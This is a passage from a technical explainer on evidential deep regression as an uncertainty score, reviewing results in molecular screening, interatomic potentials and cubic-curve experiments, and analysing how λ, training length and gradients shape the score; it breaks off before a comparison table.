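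If a chemist uses every prediction, the ensemble has the smaller error in all seven rows. The evidential network does better once a filter removes the doubtful predictions, and much better on solubility, atomization energy and docking. Its uncertainty score is nearly useless on lipophilicity, where removing 95% of the molecules only lowers the error from 0.55 to 0.50. Soleimany and colleagues write that the evidential network had the lowest error among the most certain 5% of predictions on three of the four smaller datasets, including solvation energy. But in their table, the ensemble has the lower average error on solvation energy, although the ranges overlap. These figures are noisy because 5% of the test data in the smaller datasets is at most 50 molecules.

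In the docking test, the rank correlation between score and error was only 0.16 for the evidential network and 0.04 for the ensemble, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Yet discarding half of the molecules cut the root mean squared error from 5.60 to 1.55, which means the discarded half had an error of about 7.8. A likely explanation is that a few predictions were wildly wrong and the score caught most of those, but ordered the ordinary errors poorly. Rank correlation counts every molecule equally, while root mean squared error depends mostly on the largest errors, so it is more relevant for a monitor that only has to catch very large errors.

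Soleimany and colleagues also varied λ, the weight of the evidence penalty, from 0 to 2. The networks went from overconfident to underconfident as λ increased, and on three of the four smaller datasets some value of λ gave better calibration than the ensemble. They present this as convenient because a chemist can tune λ until the intervals fit. They chose 0.2 after looking at curves computed on test molecules, which slightly favours their method. A more serious problem is that the intervals apparently use only the epistemic variance, but they have to cover the recorded values, which include noise. Tuning λ for calibration therefore increases the epistemic variance until it matches the total error. The resulting error bars may be useful, but their size no longer has much to do with what the network has not learned.

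### Choosing what to learn next

Researchers can also use the same score to choose which molecules to add to the training data. In active learning, they train a network on a small set, score the remaining molecules, and add the most uncertain ones to the training set for the next round. Soleimany and colleagues simulated this on QM9, where the answers were already available. They started from a random 15% of the training data, added molecules in six rounds, and retrained the network from scratch each time.

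The evidential network matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset with over 60% less data. It needed 21% of the training data to reach an error of 7.0, while a network that selected molecules using dropout needed 55%. Part of that gap arose because networks trained with dropout were less accurate even with all the data. The ensemble had the lowest error overall, but every member had to be retrained in every round. Evidential selection lowered the error by up to 18% compared with random selection for the same kind of network, and at every stage the reduction was at least as large as with the other two methods.

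An earlier workshop paper with the same title, by Soleimany, Amini and colleagues (2020), includes a control that adds the molecules with the largest actual errors to the bond-graph network's training set. These errors would be unknown in real use. The control worked no better than adding molecules at random, while adding the most uncertain ones did help. The molecules with the largest errors may be oddities from which the network learns little about the rest. The comparison is some of the better evidence that the uncertainty score reflects more than the size of the error, though it comes from a single dataset.

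For docking, the goal was to find the best binders rather than to train an accurate network. The search started from about 500 random molecules and repeatedly picked those with the highest sum of predicted score and twice the uncertainty. The evidential version found over half of the 500 best molecules after checking fewer than 2,000 of the 50,240. When each method had checked 1,675, the ensemble had found about 5% more of the best molecules than the evidential network, which had found about 6% more than dropout. However, earlier work on the same data had found that ignoring uncertainty and picking the molecules with the best predicted scores worked even better. Using the evidential uncertainty did make the chosen molecules more varied, which a chemist may also want.

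### A search for antibiotics

Of these experiments, the screen in the 2021 paper is the closest to a working monitor. Soleimany and colleagues trained the network on 2,335 compounds that Stokes and colleagues had tested on *E. coli* for a 2020 study. The network learned to predict OD600, a measure of how cloudy a bacterial culture becomes, so a low value means the compound stopped the bacteria from growing. Most of the compounds had little effect on growth. To keep them from dominating the training, the team sampled compounds with an OD600 above 0.2 with a probability of 0.1. They set λ to 0.1 for this network.

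The selection then had four steps:

1. The network predicted an OD600 and an epistemic variance for each of the 6,111 compounds in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library maintained by the Broad Institute.
2. The team ranked the compounds by predicted OD600 and kept the 50 lowest.
3. They ranked those 50 by variance and removed every compound whose confidence fell below a chosen percentile of the group. The 50th percentile leaves 25 compounds, the 80th leaves 10 and the 90th leaves 5.
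4. They looked up the growth that Stokes and colleagues had measured, and counted a compound as a hit if its OD600 was below 0.2.

Without the filter, the hit rate was 78%. It rose as the cut-off became stricter and reached over 95%. Filtering by the ensemble's uncertainty also raised the hit rate, but by less.

A flag in this system removes a compound from the list. If the flag is wrong, the laboratory never tests a working antibiotic, whereas a missed error wastes one assay on a compound that does nothing. Suppose that all 50 compounds have measurements, so that 78% means 39 hits and 11 failures, and that a cut-off keeps 20 compounds, of which 19 are hits. The hit rate rises to 95%, but the filter has removed 20 hits along with 10 failures, so two thirds of its flags were wrong. A laboratory that can run 50 assays should test everything. One that can run only 20 would get 19 hits with the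 filter, instead of the 15 or 16 expected from a random 20.

A random 20 is a weak comparison, though, because the laboratory could instead take the 20 compounds with the lowest predicted OD600, without using uncertainty. The 78% baseline covers the whole top 50, so a shorter list might have had a higher hit rate anyway. Still, the filter seems to have done more than shorten the list by predicted activity. Across the library, compounds with stronger predicted activity tended to have higher uncertainty, so a filter on confidence would tend to remove the most extreme predictions, which a shorter list ranked by activity would keep.

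The hit rate is also based on few compounds. Only 162 of the 6,111 compounds had a measured OD600, and the hit rate includes only candidates from those 162. At the 90th percentile, each compound changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points. Soleimany and colleagues averaged over ten runs, but every run used the same measurements, so the runs are not independent screens. They acknowledge that the screen was retrospective and call for tests in which the network picks untested compounds.

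The filter also cannot recover active compounds that the network wrongly predicts to be inactive, because they never enter the top 50. To find them, a laboratory would have to test some compounds with high uncertainty, whereas this filter selects those with low uncertainty.

Missed errors do little harm in this screen because the laboratory tests every compound that passes. They would do more harm if a confident prediction replaced the test. One of the team's additional datasets contains lethal doses, and a chemist who skipped a toxicity test because the network was confident could let a poisonous compound through. The filter was also much less effective on that dataset, where the error fell from 0.56 for all molecules to 0.45 for the 5% with the most confident predictions. The ensemble's result was almost the same.

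### When the network moves the atoms

Chemists also use neural networks to simulate how atoms move. The network acts as an interatomic potential, which gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. The simulation moves the atoms a tiny step, runs the network on the new positions, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. One bad force can drive two atoms into each other and ruin the rest of the simulation. A monitor that flags unreliable predictions can stop the simulation and switch to a quantum-mechanical calculation, which is accurate but slow, so flagging a reliable prediction wastes time.

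*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared four scores for this purpose: the disagreement of an ensemble, the variance from a Gaussian output head, the epistemic variance from evidential regression, and a Gaussian mixture score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. Samuel Goldman, a joint first author of the 2021 screening paper, also co-wrote this one, so the comparison is not fully independent, but he had no obvious reason to make evidential regression look bad.

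The first test used the rMD17 dataset, which contains snapshots of ten small organic molecules in motion, with training and test snapshots taken from the same simulations. Here evidential regression ranked the errors best and led on every measure except calibration. However, its scores fell into two separate bands and spanned eight orders of magnitude. Tan and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushed ν, α and β towards zero. Very small values of ν and α − 1 make the epistemic variance very large, though the scores can still be in the right order.

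The second test used ammonia, a molecule of four atoms that can flip inside out like an umbrella. The networks were trained on only 78 arrangements of its atoms, with energies up to 5 kcal/mol, and tested on 200 arrangements with energies up to 100 kcal/mol. The ensemble and the Gaussian mixture now did best on all measures. Evidential regression still ranked errors fairly well, and the Gaussian head came last.

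Tan and colleagues ran 100 short ammonia simulations at each of four temperatures with each method. Half of the ensemble's simulations stayed physically sensible, compared with 42% for evidential regression, 33% for the Gaussian mixture and 25% for the Gaussian head. They then used each method's uncertainty score to find new training examples, shifting atoms in the direction that increased the uncertainty while keeping the energy plausible. After two rounds and 40 new examples, the share of physically sensible simulations had risen by 52 percentage points for the Gaussian mixture and by roughly 30 to 40 for the others. Only the ensemble learned to predict the energy barrier for the flip accurately.

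The third test used silica glass structures of 699 atoms each, and the test structures were far outside the training range. All four scores ranked the errors reasonably well, but which one was best depended on the measure. Tan and colleagues judged evidential regression arguably the worst. When they used it to search for new training examples, it led to structures with lower energies than any in the training data, while the other scores led to high-energy structures.

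Tan and colleagues conclude that evidential regression was not the preferable choice in any of the three tests. This seems to conflict with its ranking on rMD17 unless accuracy and calibration also count, and the ensemble did make the smallest errors there. The ensemble's disadvantage is again the computation it requires, here about five times the training time and memory of a single network. It also requires more computation in use. Simulating one nanosecond of silica takes 4 million steps, so the ensemble of four used for silica needs 16 million network runs instead of 4 million.

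Chemists keep trying to improve the evidential version because ensembles take more computation. Forces have a direction, so if the molecule rotates, the uncertainty about a force should rotate with it. The standard evidential method, which produces four outputs for a single number, cannot express this. In *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) replace the single variance with a 3 × 3 matrix that rotates with the molecule. They report better calibration than deep ensembles on water, silica glass and two collections of molecules, at about 4.5 times the speed. These are again the developers' own results, and better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking of errors. Still, they suggest that some of the weakness Tan and colleagues found comes from the one-number version rather than from the evidential approach as a whole.

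Another repair computes the evidence from how densely training examples surround a new input. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to predict how cells respond when a biologist switches off or otherwise alters a gene that was absent from the training data. Its network estimates the density around the new gene in its internal representation, so evidence falls by design where training examples are sparse. The NeurIPS reviewer had found that the original method lacked such a structural reason for evidence to fall. Filtering out predictions with poor scores improved accuracy by over 3% compared with similar methods, but the score also includes the spread of the predicted response, so this gain does not come from the evidence alone.

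### Ranking errors and measuring ignorance

A good ranking shows that a filter would have worked on the molecules in the test, but it does not resolve the NeurIPS reviewer's doubt about whether the score measures uncertainty in the model or noise in the data. The antibiotic data are laboratory measurements, and the hit rate would still rise if the network had only learned which kinds of compound give scattered results.

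The simulation data allow a cleaner test. Tan and colleagues point out that the training forces come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which have no measurement noise, so the errors reflect what the network has failed to learn. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) counts the approximations in such calculations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. But within each of these datasets the same method produced the training and test values, so its approximations add little to the measured error. A score that measured epistemic uncertainty should therefore do well on these data, especially on atomic arrangements unlike any in training. Instead, the evidential score ranked errors best when the test snapshots came from the same simulations as the training data, and on ammonia it did worse than both the ensemble and a simple measure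 of distance from the training examples.

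## How training speed set the reported uncertainty in the cubic-curve experiments

In their AAAI 2023 paper, Meinert and colleagues show that the loss cannot determine all four of the network's outputs. They argue that the epistemic score mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The simulation results are hard to explain if the score instead reflects how much relevant data the network has seen.

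### One predictive distribution, many sets of outputs

The marginal likelihood loss fixes only the centre, width and degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution, so it cannot separate ν from β. In the railway crossing example, with γ = 2 and α = 3, the pair ν = 4 and β = 8 gave a predictive width of about 1.8 minutes. Other pairs give exactly the same width:

| ν | β | Predictive width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty per minute of error, before λ |
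|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1.83 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.83 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

All three rows assign the same probability to every possible delay, so a million recorded delays at this crossing would fit them equally well. Yet most of the variance counts as noise in the top row and as ignorance in the bottom row. The total variance is 5 in every row, and the split depends only on ν, because the epistemic share is 1/(1 + ν). In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove that with this loss no single set of outputs is best, either here or in classification with a Dirichlet distribution.

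The evidence penalty is always smallest in the row with the lowest ν. Because recorded delays almost never equal the prediction exactly, the network can lower the loss by lowering ν and β together. This holds whether a crossing has ten recorded trains or ten thousand. As ν approaches zero, the epistemic variance approaches 5 and the aleatoric variance approaches zero. Meinert and colleagues conclude that a loss with this property provides no information about how to divide the uncertainty.

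They also give a more general reason for doubt, which is that the gap between a prediction and the recorded target combines noise with the model's error. Nobody can separate the two at a single input without assuming that they vary smoothly between inputs and knowing something about one of them in advance.

### Early errors push ν down

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic-curve experiment to find out why the method had produced sensible results there and in several applications. They generated 1,000 points from the same noisy curve, spread uniformly over the training range from −4 to 4. They trained a shallow network for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, with λ = 0.01. They used the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size for each weight, with an initial learning rate of 0.0005. They did this 50 times with different random starting weights. The networks varied somewhat,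 but they reproduced the result Amini and colleagues had reported. When tested between −7 and 7, they gave high epistemic uncertainty where they had seen no data.

Meinert and colleagues also tracked the outputs during training and averaged them over the 50 networks. The evidence penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the error. An untrained network typically predicts values near 0 everywhere. At x = 0 this is about right, and the average error of 2.4 comes entirely from noise. At x = 4 the target is about 64, and so is the error. The penalty therefore initially pushes ν down roughly 27 times as hard at the ends of the curve as in the middle.

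As the fit improves, the errors shrink and push ν down less. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the earliest epochs largely determined how small ν became. They conclude that the method uses the speed of convergence at each input as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, which they think stretches the usual definition.

Training speed has some justification as a stand-in for the amount of data, because the network sees more examples from dense regions in each epoch and so often fits them sooner. But convergence also depends on the shape of the curve. The training points in this experiment were spread evenly, so a count of relevant observations should be about the same around x = 3.5 as around x = 0, but the early errors were far larger at 3.5.

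There are no training points beyond x = 4, so the rise in uncertainty there is an extrapolation. ν falls from the middle of the curve to its ends, and the network probably continues that trend outside the data. If so, the cubic curve is a favourable test, because its largest early errors lie next to the regions without data. By the same reasoning, a curve with a tall peak in the middle would be a harder test, because ν would be lowest at the peak and the network might become more confident farther from the data.

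### The valley of constant width

The penalty by itself would push ν too low. Meinert and colleagues added a penalty of the error times ν to other likelihoods that do not depend on ν. Even with a very small λ, ν quickly fell to zero within the computer's precision, especially with optimisers that use momentum, which keeps them moving in the direction of earlier steps. Differences in ν between inputs were then useless as an uncertainty score.

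In evidential regression, ν also affects the predictive width, which later slows its fall. At the start, the errors are much larger than the width, so a wider distribution has a higher likelihood. Lowering ν widens the distribution, so the likelihood and the penalty both drive ν down. After some epochs, the predictions have improved and the distribution is too wide. Narrowing it now raises the likelihood, which counteracts any further fall in ν. How much ν changes during this stage depends on λ.

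Once the predictive width reaches about 3, the true standard deviation of the noise, the fit enters what Meinert and colleagues call the valley, a path through the loss along which the width stays constant while the evidence decreases. ν and β fall together, as they do from the top row of the table to the bottom. The errors are small by then, so the penalty has only a weak effect and both parameters fall slowly.

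After 500 epochs, the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 in the middle of the curve, but the correct value was 3 everywhere. The likelihood and the penalty push α in opposite directions, so it settled near 2, although normally distributed noise corresponds to a very large α. The predictive width, however, was close to 3.

Together, these figures imply that ν was about 0.03 at the peak. If ν is read as a count of observations, the predicted mean is based on three hundredths of an observation, in a dataset with about 125 points per unit of x. The epistemic standard deviation would be about 4.2, so the epistemic score contains nearly all the noise. The shape of the aleatoric estimate is also consistent with this account. When the width is constant, the estimate is largest where ν is largest, which is in the middle, where the early errors were small. Tan and colleagues' networks for molecular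 simulation, in which training pushed ν, α and β towards zero, fit the same pattern.

### Training length

The sceptical NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the uncertainty estimates would persist after much longer training. They should not persist if the fit is drifting along the valley. In the crossing example, moving from ν = 4 and β = 8 to ν = 0.25 and β = 2 raises the epistemic variance from 1 to 4, while the prediction, the predictive width and the data stay the same. A monitor with a variance threshold of 2 would accept the prediction if training stopped early and flag it if training continued.

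The usual rules for when to stop training don't detect this drift, because neither the validation error nor the validation likelihood changes along the valley. Engineers often keep the version of a network with the lowest validation error, as Amini and colleagues did for their depth network, which they trained for 60,000 updates.

Jürgens and colleagues tracked the outputs on the same cubic curve for up to 10,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, so only the starting weights differed. They replaced the evidence penalty with a term that rewards entropy, a measure of the spread of the second-order distribution. Without that term, ν increased during training, so the variance of the predicted mean fell. The penalty therefore affects whether the score rises or falls during training. They also report high variability between runs, which they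 attribute to the ambiguity of the outputs.

To check the size of the epistemic score, they resampled the training data 100 times and trained an ordinary Gaussian network on each sample. The spread of those networks' predictions shows how much the fitted curve depends on the particular training sample, which is what an epistemic score should estimate. The evidential network's mean prediction closely matched the ordinary networks' average prediction, but its epistemic uncertainty did not match their spread, with or without the entropy term.

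A companion experiment on binary classification used 40 runs of up to 15,000 epochs. With the marginal likelihood loss alone, the two evidential outputs varied widely between runs. Adding the entropy term substantially reduced this variation, but the resulting distributions were still far from the reference, including in the region without data. Changing λ by orders of magnitude did little to bring them closer.

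The epistemic score was also a problem during training in *MEDL-U* (2023), a system that automatically labels objects with three-dimensional boxes. With only the evidential loss and its penalty, the average epistemic uncertainties were excessively high and differed hugely between the parameters of a box. An additional loss term reduced both problems. The averages then generally fell during training, as one would expect when a network is learning, but this decline depended on the added term.

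A single stopping time may also suit some inputs better than others. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) studied ordinary networks that predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the targets fall. These networks began to overfit the noisy regions before they had finished fitting the cleaner ones, so the best stopping epoch was a compromise. The experiment used no evidential outputs, but if an evidential score depends on how far learning has progressed, the difference in scores between noisy and cleaner regions will partly depend on when training stopped.

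### Seeds, learning rate and λ

Meinert and Lavin had already seen large differences between networks in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021), where they trained 100 networks on synthetic data with two targets. On average, ν dropped significantly where the data were sparse, as it should, but some networks did not converge to this solution. The pattern also depended strongly on dataset size. The networks badly overfitted when trained on fewer points, and ν became high everywhere when they were trained on more. This rise in ν is expected, because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

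More recent figures come from classification. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained each of its methods with three seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On detecting images far from the training data, the evidential result had a standard deviation of 0.027 across seeds, compared with 0.001 for a deep ensemble. On deciding which predictions to withhold, the evidential method's standard deviation was not unusual, at 0.020 compared with 0.012. Three seeds give only a rough standard deviation, and the figures are only indirect evidence about regression because classifiers have a different loss.

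There is less evidence about the learning rate. Amini and colleagues used 0.005 on the cubic curve and Meinert and colleagues used a rate ten times smaller, 0.0005, and the epistemic uncertainty rose outside the data in both cases. But the two experiments also differed in network size and training length, so they do not show how much the learning rate alone changes the score.

Researchers have varied λ much more often. *Trustworthy Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Reliability-Aware Multi-Engine Fusion* (2026), which predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, tested four values with 20 seeds each:

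| λ | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Standard deviation of calibration error between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.824 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.814 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.078 | 0.019 |

Prediction accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error grew more than fivefold. An engineer who tuned λ for accuracy would choose 0.01 and get three times the calibration error of the smallest λ.

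On other data, a larger λ helps. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), raising λ to 0.05 on the QM9 molecules increased the share of targets inside the 90% intervals from 55% to 69%. That is still far below 90%, and the prediction error rose.

The best value of λ can differ between targets in the same dataset. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a study of earth system science, found no single λ that gave the best calibration on all three of its regression tasks. Training a separate network for each task helped, but the best values differed from those of the joint network. Calibration was still imperfect after extensive tuning.

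The aleatoric estimate can be less stable than it was on the cubic curve. In *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023), which adapts the method to predict quantiles, a stronger penalty inflated both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. This makes it hard to choose λ by rule, and an engineer who changes it will probably also need to reset the monitor's threshold.

### New definitions and a modified penalty

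Since the predictive width came out near the true noise, Meinert and colleagues propose using it as the aleatoric uncertainty. For the epistemic uncertainty they keep the ratio between the two original standard deviations, which is 1/√ν. The new definitions are therefore

- aleatoric: √(β(1 + ν)/(να))
- epistemic: 1/√ν

On the cubic curve, the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.7 to about 3. A small bias remains because α stays near 2, so the width of the Student-t doesn't exactly equal the standard deviation of normal noise. Most of the uncertainty that had looked epistemic inside the training range is now part of the aleatoric estimate.

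The new definitions give all three rows of the crossing table the same aleatoric uncertainty, 1.83 minutes. But the epistemic values are 0.5, 1 and 2, so the epistemic score is as ambiguous as before. It is also a ratio without units, so a chemist or driver cannot read it as an error bar. Jürgens and colleagues object to measures that count only ν as evidence, since α also affects the spread of the second-order distribution. They criticize the original variance, but their objection seems to apply at least as much to 1/√ν, which depends only on ν.

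The second proposal changes the penalty so that noisy data no longer lower ν so much. Much as Amini and colleagues had done in their experiment with uneven noise, Meinert and colleagues divide the error by the predictive width w:

λ |(y − γ)/w|ᵖ (2ν + α), with p = 1 or 2.

On the cubic curve the change made no significant difference, as they expected, because the noise there is the same everywhere.

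They also tried to simplify the whole method by replacing the Student-t with a normal distribution of variance σ² = β/ν. The network no longer needs α, and with p = 2 the loss becomes

log σ² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)²/σ².

They trained this version 50 times on the cubic curve for 500 epochs, with λ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.005. The average uncertainties looked similar to those from the original loss but varied significantly more between seeds. The simpler loss is still ambiguous, because halving ν and β together leaves σ² unchanged. Halving them also lowers the penalty, so ν still tends to fall regardless of the data.

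Based on this comparison, they argue that the original method works as well as it does because it spreads the evidence over ν and α and ties both to the predictive width. This slows convergence and makes the result depend less on the random starting values. They consider the more stable score worth its small bias in most applications. On this account, much of the practical value of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which *Deep Evidential Regression* presented as a principled way to represent evidence, comes from slowing the optimiser.

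### A test with uneven noise

Meinert and colleagues also tested the original penalty on a curve with uneven noise. The curve equals 1 within 0.0025 of x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 left of the centre and 0.1 right of it. They generated 1,000 points and trained for 600 epochs with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001.

The pulse is so narrow that the network underfits it, and a good epistemic score should be high there. The score should also be about equal on the two sides of the pulse if they have the same amount of data and differ only in noise. With the original penalty, the epistemic score was asymmetric because it partly reflected the extra noise on the right. With the simplified loss, which divides the error by the predicted spread, the score was symmetric, though it again varied between seeds. The aleatoric estimate also improved, but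 it still rose around the pulse, since a larger predicted variance lowers the loss wherever the fit is poor.

This supports the NeurIPS reviewer's argument about "confused evidence". It also suggests that Amini and colleagues succeeded earlier with uneven noise because of the changed penalty. But the experiment uses an artificial curve with one input, and the improved loss differs from the original in its distribution as well as its penalty.

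### The depth network again

The new definitions did worse on real images. Meinert and colleagues reran the depth experiment with the original code, changing only the formula for the uncertainty. 1/√ν was less helpful than the original epistemic score when they discarded uncertain pixels and checked calibration. The predictive width performed almost the same as the original score, although the new definitions treat it as aleatoric.

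The two can be so similar because, when ν is close to zero, the original epistemic standard deviation is approximately the predictive width times √(α/(α − 1)). This factor is 1.4 when α is 2 and approaches 1 as α grows. In the valley, the original score is therefore roughly the width of the whole predictive distribution. It can still help identify errors, since a wide distribution indicates a doubtful prediction whatever the cause.

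Why the predictive width should be large on unfamiliar images is less clear. Meinert and colleagues say they can only speculate because the dataset is so complex. In their synthetic experiments, the width far exceeded the true noise wherever the model was very uncertain. If the true noise is small, as it may be in much of a depth image, a large width mostly indicates that the model fits poorly.

To test this, they removed the evidence and trained an ordinary Gaussian head. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 updates, and by 45,000 it was less well calibrated but better at separating the indoor images from the outdoor driving scenes. They expect a similar change explains evidential regression's good results on this task.

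The experiment is the most direct evidence here that training length changes which task an uncertainty score suits. Stopping this network early gives more reliable intervals, while training it for longer makes it better at detecting unfamiliar scenes. The experiment also adds a Gaussian-head baseline for unfamiliar images, which *Deep Evidential Regression* lacked. The comparison is useful because a Gaussian head is as fast as an evidential network and has a simpler loss.

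### A heuristic with useful rankings

Meinert and colleagues call evidential regression a heuristic rather than an exact way to quantify uncertainty. They argue that the size of the epistemic score has no Bayesian or frequentist meaning, and that only relative changes in it are informative. They acknowledge that their own proposals do not fix the underlying problem, and they suspect that no purely loss-based method can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly.

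They do not advise against using evidential deep learning. Nobody can observe a model's true epistemic uncertainty, and many applications do not need it. If a monitor only has to pass doubtful outputs to a person, a score that needs no unfamiliar examples during training is still valuable, provided the user validates it carefully on the application.

This conclusion fits the molecular results, where the score often ranked errors well even though its size depended on λ. A network plausibly still makes larger errors on inputs it was slow to learn, so convergence speed could rank errors usefully without measuring how much data the network has seen. The ranking would be wrong for inputs that the network learned slowly but eventually learned well.

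Gruich, Madhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks*, treat the score's dependence on λ as a convenience, as Soleimany and colleagues had. They trained a network on 460,328 calculated examples to predict how strongly molecules stick to metal catalyst surfaces, and compared evidential regression with an ensemble and dropout. After they rescaled each method's uncertainties to match the observed errors, evidential regression was the most trustworthy by their measures, and they consider this recalibration essential for practical screening. Rescaling corrects the size of the scores without changing their order, so it suits a method whose main strength is the relative values of its scores. The scale can change with the seed and the stopping epoch, so an engineer would need to recalibrate every newly trained network.

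Some newer work starts from similar assumptions. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, uses the epistemic variance to set the weight of the network's prediction. It describes the four outputs as "operational evidential quantities" and justifies them by their calibration, their correlation with errors and the quality of the reconstructed images.

Meinert and colleagues also suggest that researchers could deliberately use the history of convergence. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to save the network after each epoch and measure how much the prediction for a new input changes between successive versions. The method relies on the observation that networks tend to fit easy regions in early epochs and difficult ones later. Each prediction requires running several saved networks, so the method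 loses the speed that made the evidential score attractive for a monitor.

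## Why predictions improve slowly when uncertainty is high, in drug-target binding

On the cubic curve, the regions that the network learned slowly ended up with high uncertainty scores. High uncertainty also makes a network correct its predictions more slowly. Dongpin Oh and Bonggun Shin analysed this effect in *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning*. They wanted to predict drug-target affinity, which is how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. Training data for this task are often sparse or biased, so an evidential network should be uncertain about many drug-protein pairs.

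### The gradient of the prediction

At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss changes when an output changes slightly. If d = γ − y is the error, only one term of the marginal likelihood loss contains γ:

(α + ½) log(νd² + 2β(1 + ν)).

Its derivative with respect to γ is

∂L_NLL/∂γ = (2α + 1)νd / (νd² + 2β(1 + ν)).

Suppose the predicted delay at the railway crossing is 5 minutes too long, with α = 3 and β = 8. At ν = 4 the gradient is 7 × 4 × 5 / (100 + 80) = 0.78. At ν = 0.01 it is only 0.02, although the error is still 5 minutes. The squared error d² has a gradient of 2d, which is 10 in both cases.

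Oh and Shin prove that the likelihood gradient approaches zero as ν does, no matter how large the error is. Training can then end with the network assigning high uncertainty to the target instead of correcting its prediction.

Small gradients don't always slow learning. The Adam optimiser, which Oh and Shin used on their synthetic data, rescales its steps, so it would largely compensate if the gradients of all examples shrank together. But it can't correct an imbalance between examples. In one batch, an example with ν = 4 would produce a gradient on γ about 36 times as large as an example with ν = 0.01 and the same error.

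### The role of the predictive width

The proof holds β fixed while ν falls, which makes the Student-t distribution extremely wide. Dividing the top and bottom of the gradient by ν gives

(2α + 1)d / (d² + 2αw²),

where w is the predictive width. ν and β now matter only through w. The table shows the effect for the same 5-minute error, with α = 3 throughout.

| ν | β | Predictive width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Gradient |
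|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 16.4 | 4 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 800 | 18.3 | 400 | 100 | 0.02 |

Lowering ν alone widens the distribution from 1.8 to 16.4 minutes, and the gradient falls sharply. If β falls along with ν, as in the valley of constant width that Meinert and colleagues described, the gradient stays at 0.78 even though ν is just as low. Raising β to 800 while ν stays at 4 also shrinks the gradient. The formula therefore suggests that a wide predictive distribution slows learning whether the width is classed as noise or as epistemic uncertainty. Oh and Shin attribute the problem more narrowly to high epistemic uncertainty.

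Very large errors also shrink the gradient. In the crossing example with ν = 4, the gradient peaks at an error of about 4.5 minutes and then falls roughly as (2α + 1)/d. It is smaller for an error of 50 minutes (0.14) than for an error of half a minute (0.17). This makes training robust to extreme targets, but it slows learning early on, when most large errors come from targets the network has not yet learned to predict.

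The evidence penalty also affects γ, through a gradient of size λ(2ν + α) that doesn't depend on the error. With λ = 0.01, this is 0.11 at ν = 4 and 0.03 at ν = 0.01, where it exceeds the likelihood gradient. But Oh and Shin set λ to 0.0001 on two of their drug-target datasets, which would reduce the 0.03 to 0.0003. They conclude that the penalty cannot replace a loss aimed at accuracy, because its gradient also shrinks as the evidence falls.

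### The same effect in Gaussian heads

An ordinary Gaussian head has a similar problem, since the gradient of the loss with respect to its predicted mean is (μ − y)/σ², which shrinks as the predicted variance grows. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with networks trained on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but the fit was still poor after 10 million updates with the Gaussian likelihood. In further runs of 2 million updates with other optimisers, the root mean squared error never fell below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

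The network first learns roughly the best straight line and widens σ to match the errors around it. Errors above and below the line cancel out, so the fit is slow to curve. Once part of the curve starts to fit, σ shrinks there, and those examples count for more in training while the others count for less. When σ matches the size of the error everywhere, the gradient for a point with error d is about 1/d, so a point that is off by 0.01 has a gradient 30 times as large as one that is off by 0.3. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as undersampling of the badly fitted region, where the effective probability of drawing a given point fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

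The evidential gradient has the same limit. If the predictive width equals the size of the error, the formula above reduces to 1/d for any α. While the width is still smaller than the error, the Student-t gradient is smaller than the Gaussian gradient. For an error of 50 minutes and a total variance of 5, the Gaussian gradient is 10, while the Student-t gradient in the crossing example is 0.14.

Seitzer and colleagues propose a fix that multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵇ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. They write the exponent as β and call the method β-NLL, but this β is unrelated to the evidential output β. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ²⁻²ᵇ. With b = 0 this is the original likelihood, and with b = 1 the mean learns as it would from squared error. They recommend b = 0.5, which makes this gradient the same size for every example if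 σ matches the error.

They compared the losses on 12 tabular datasets and counted how often each was statistically tied with the most accurate:

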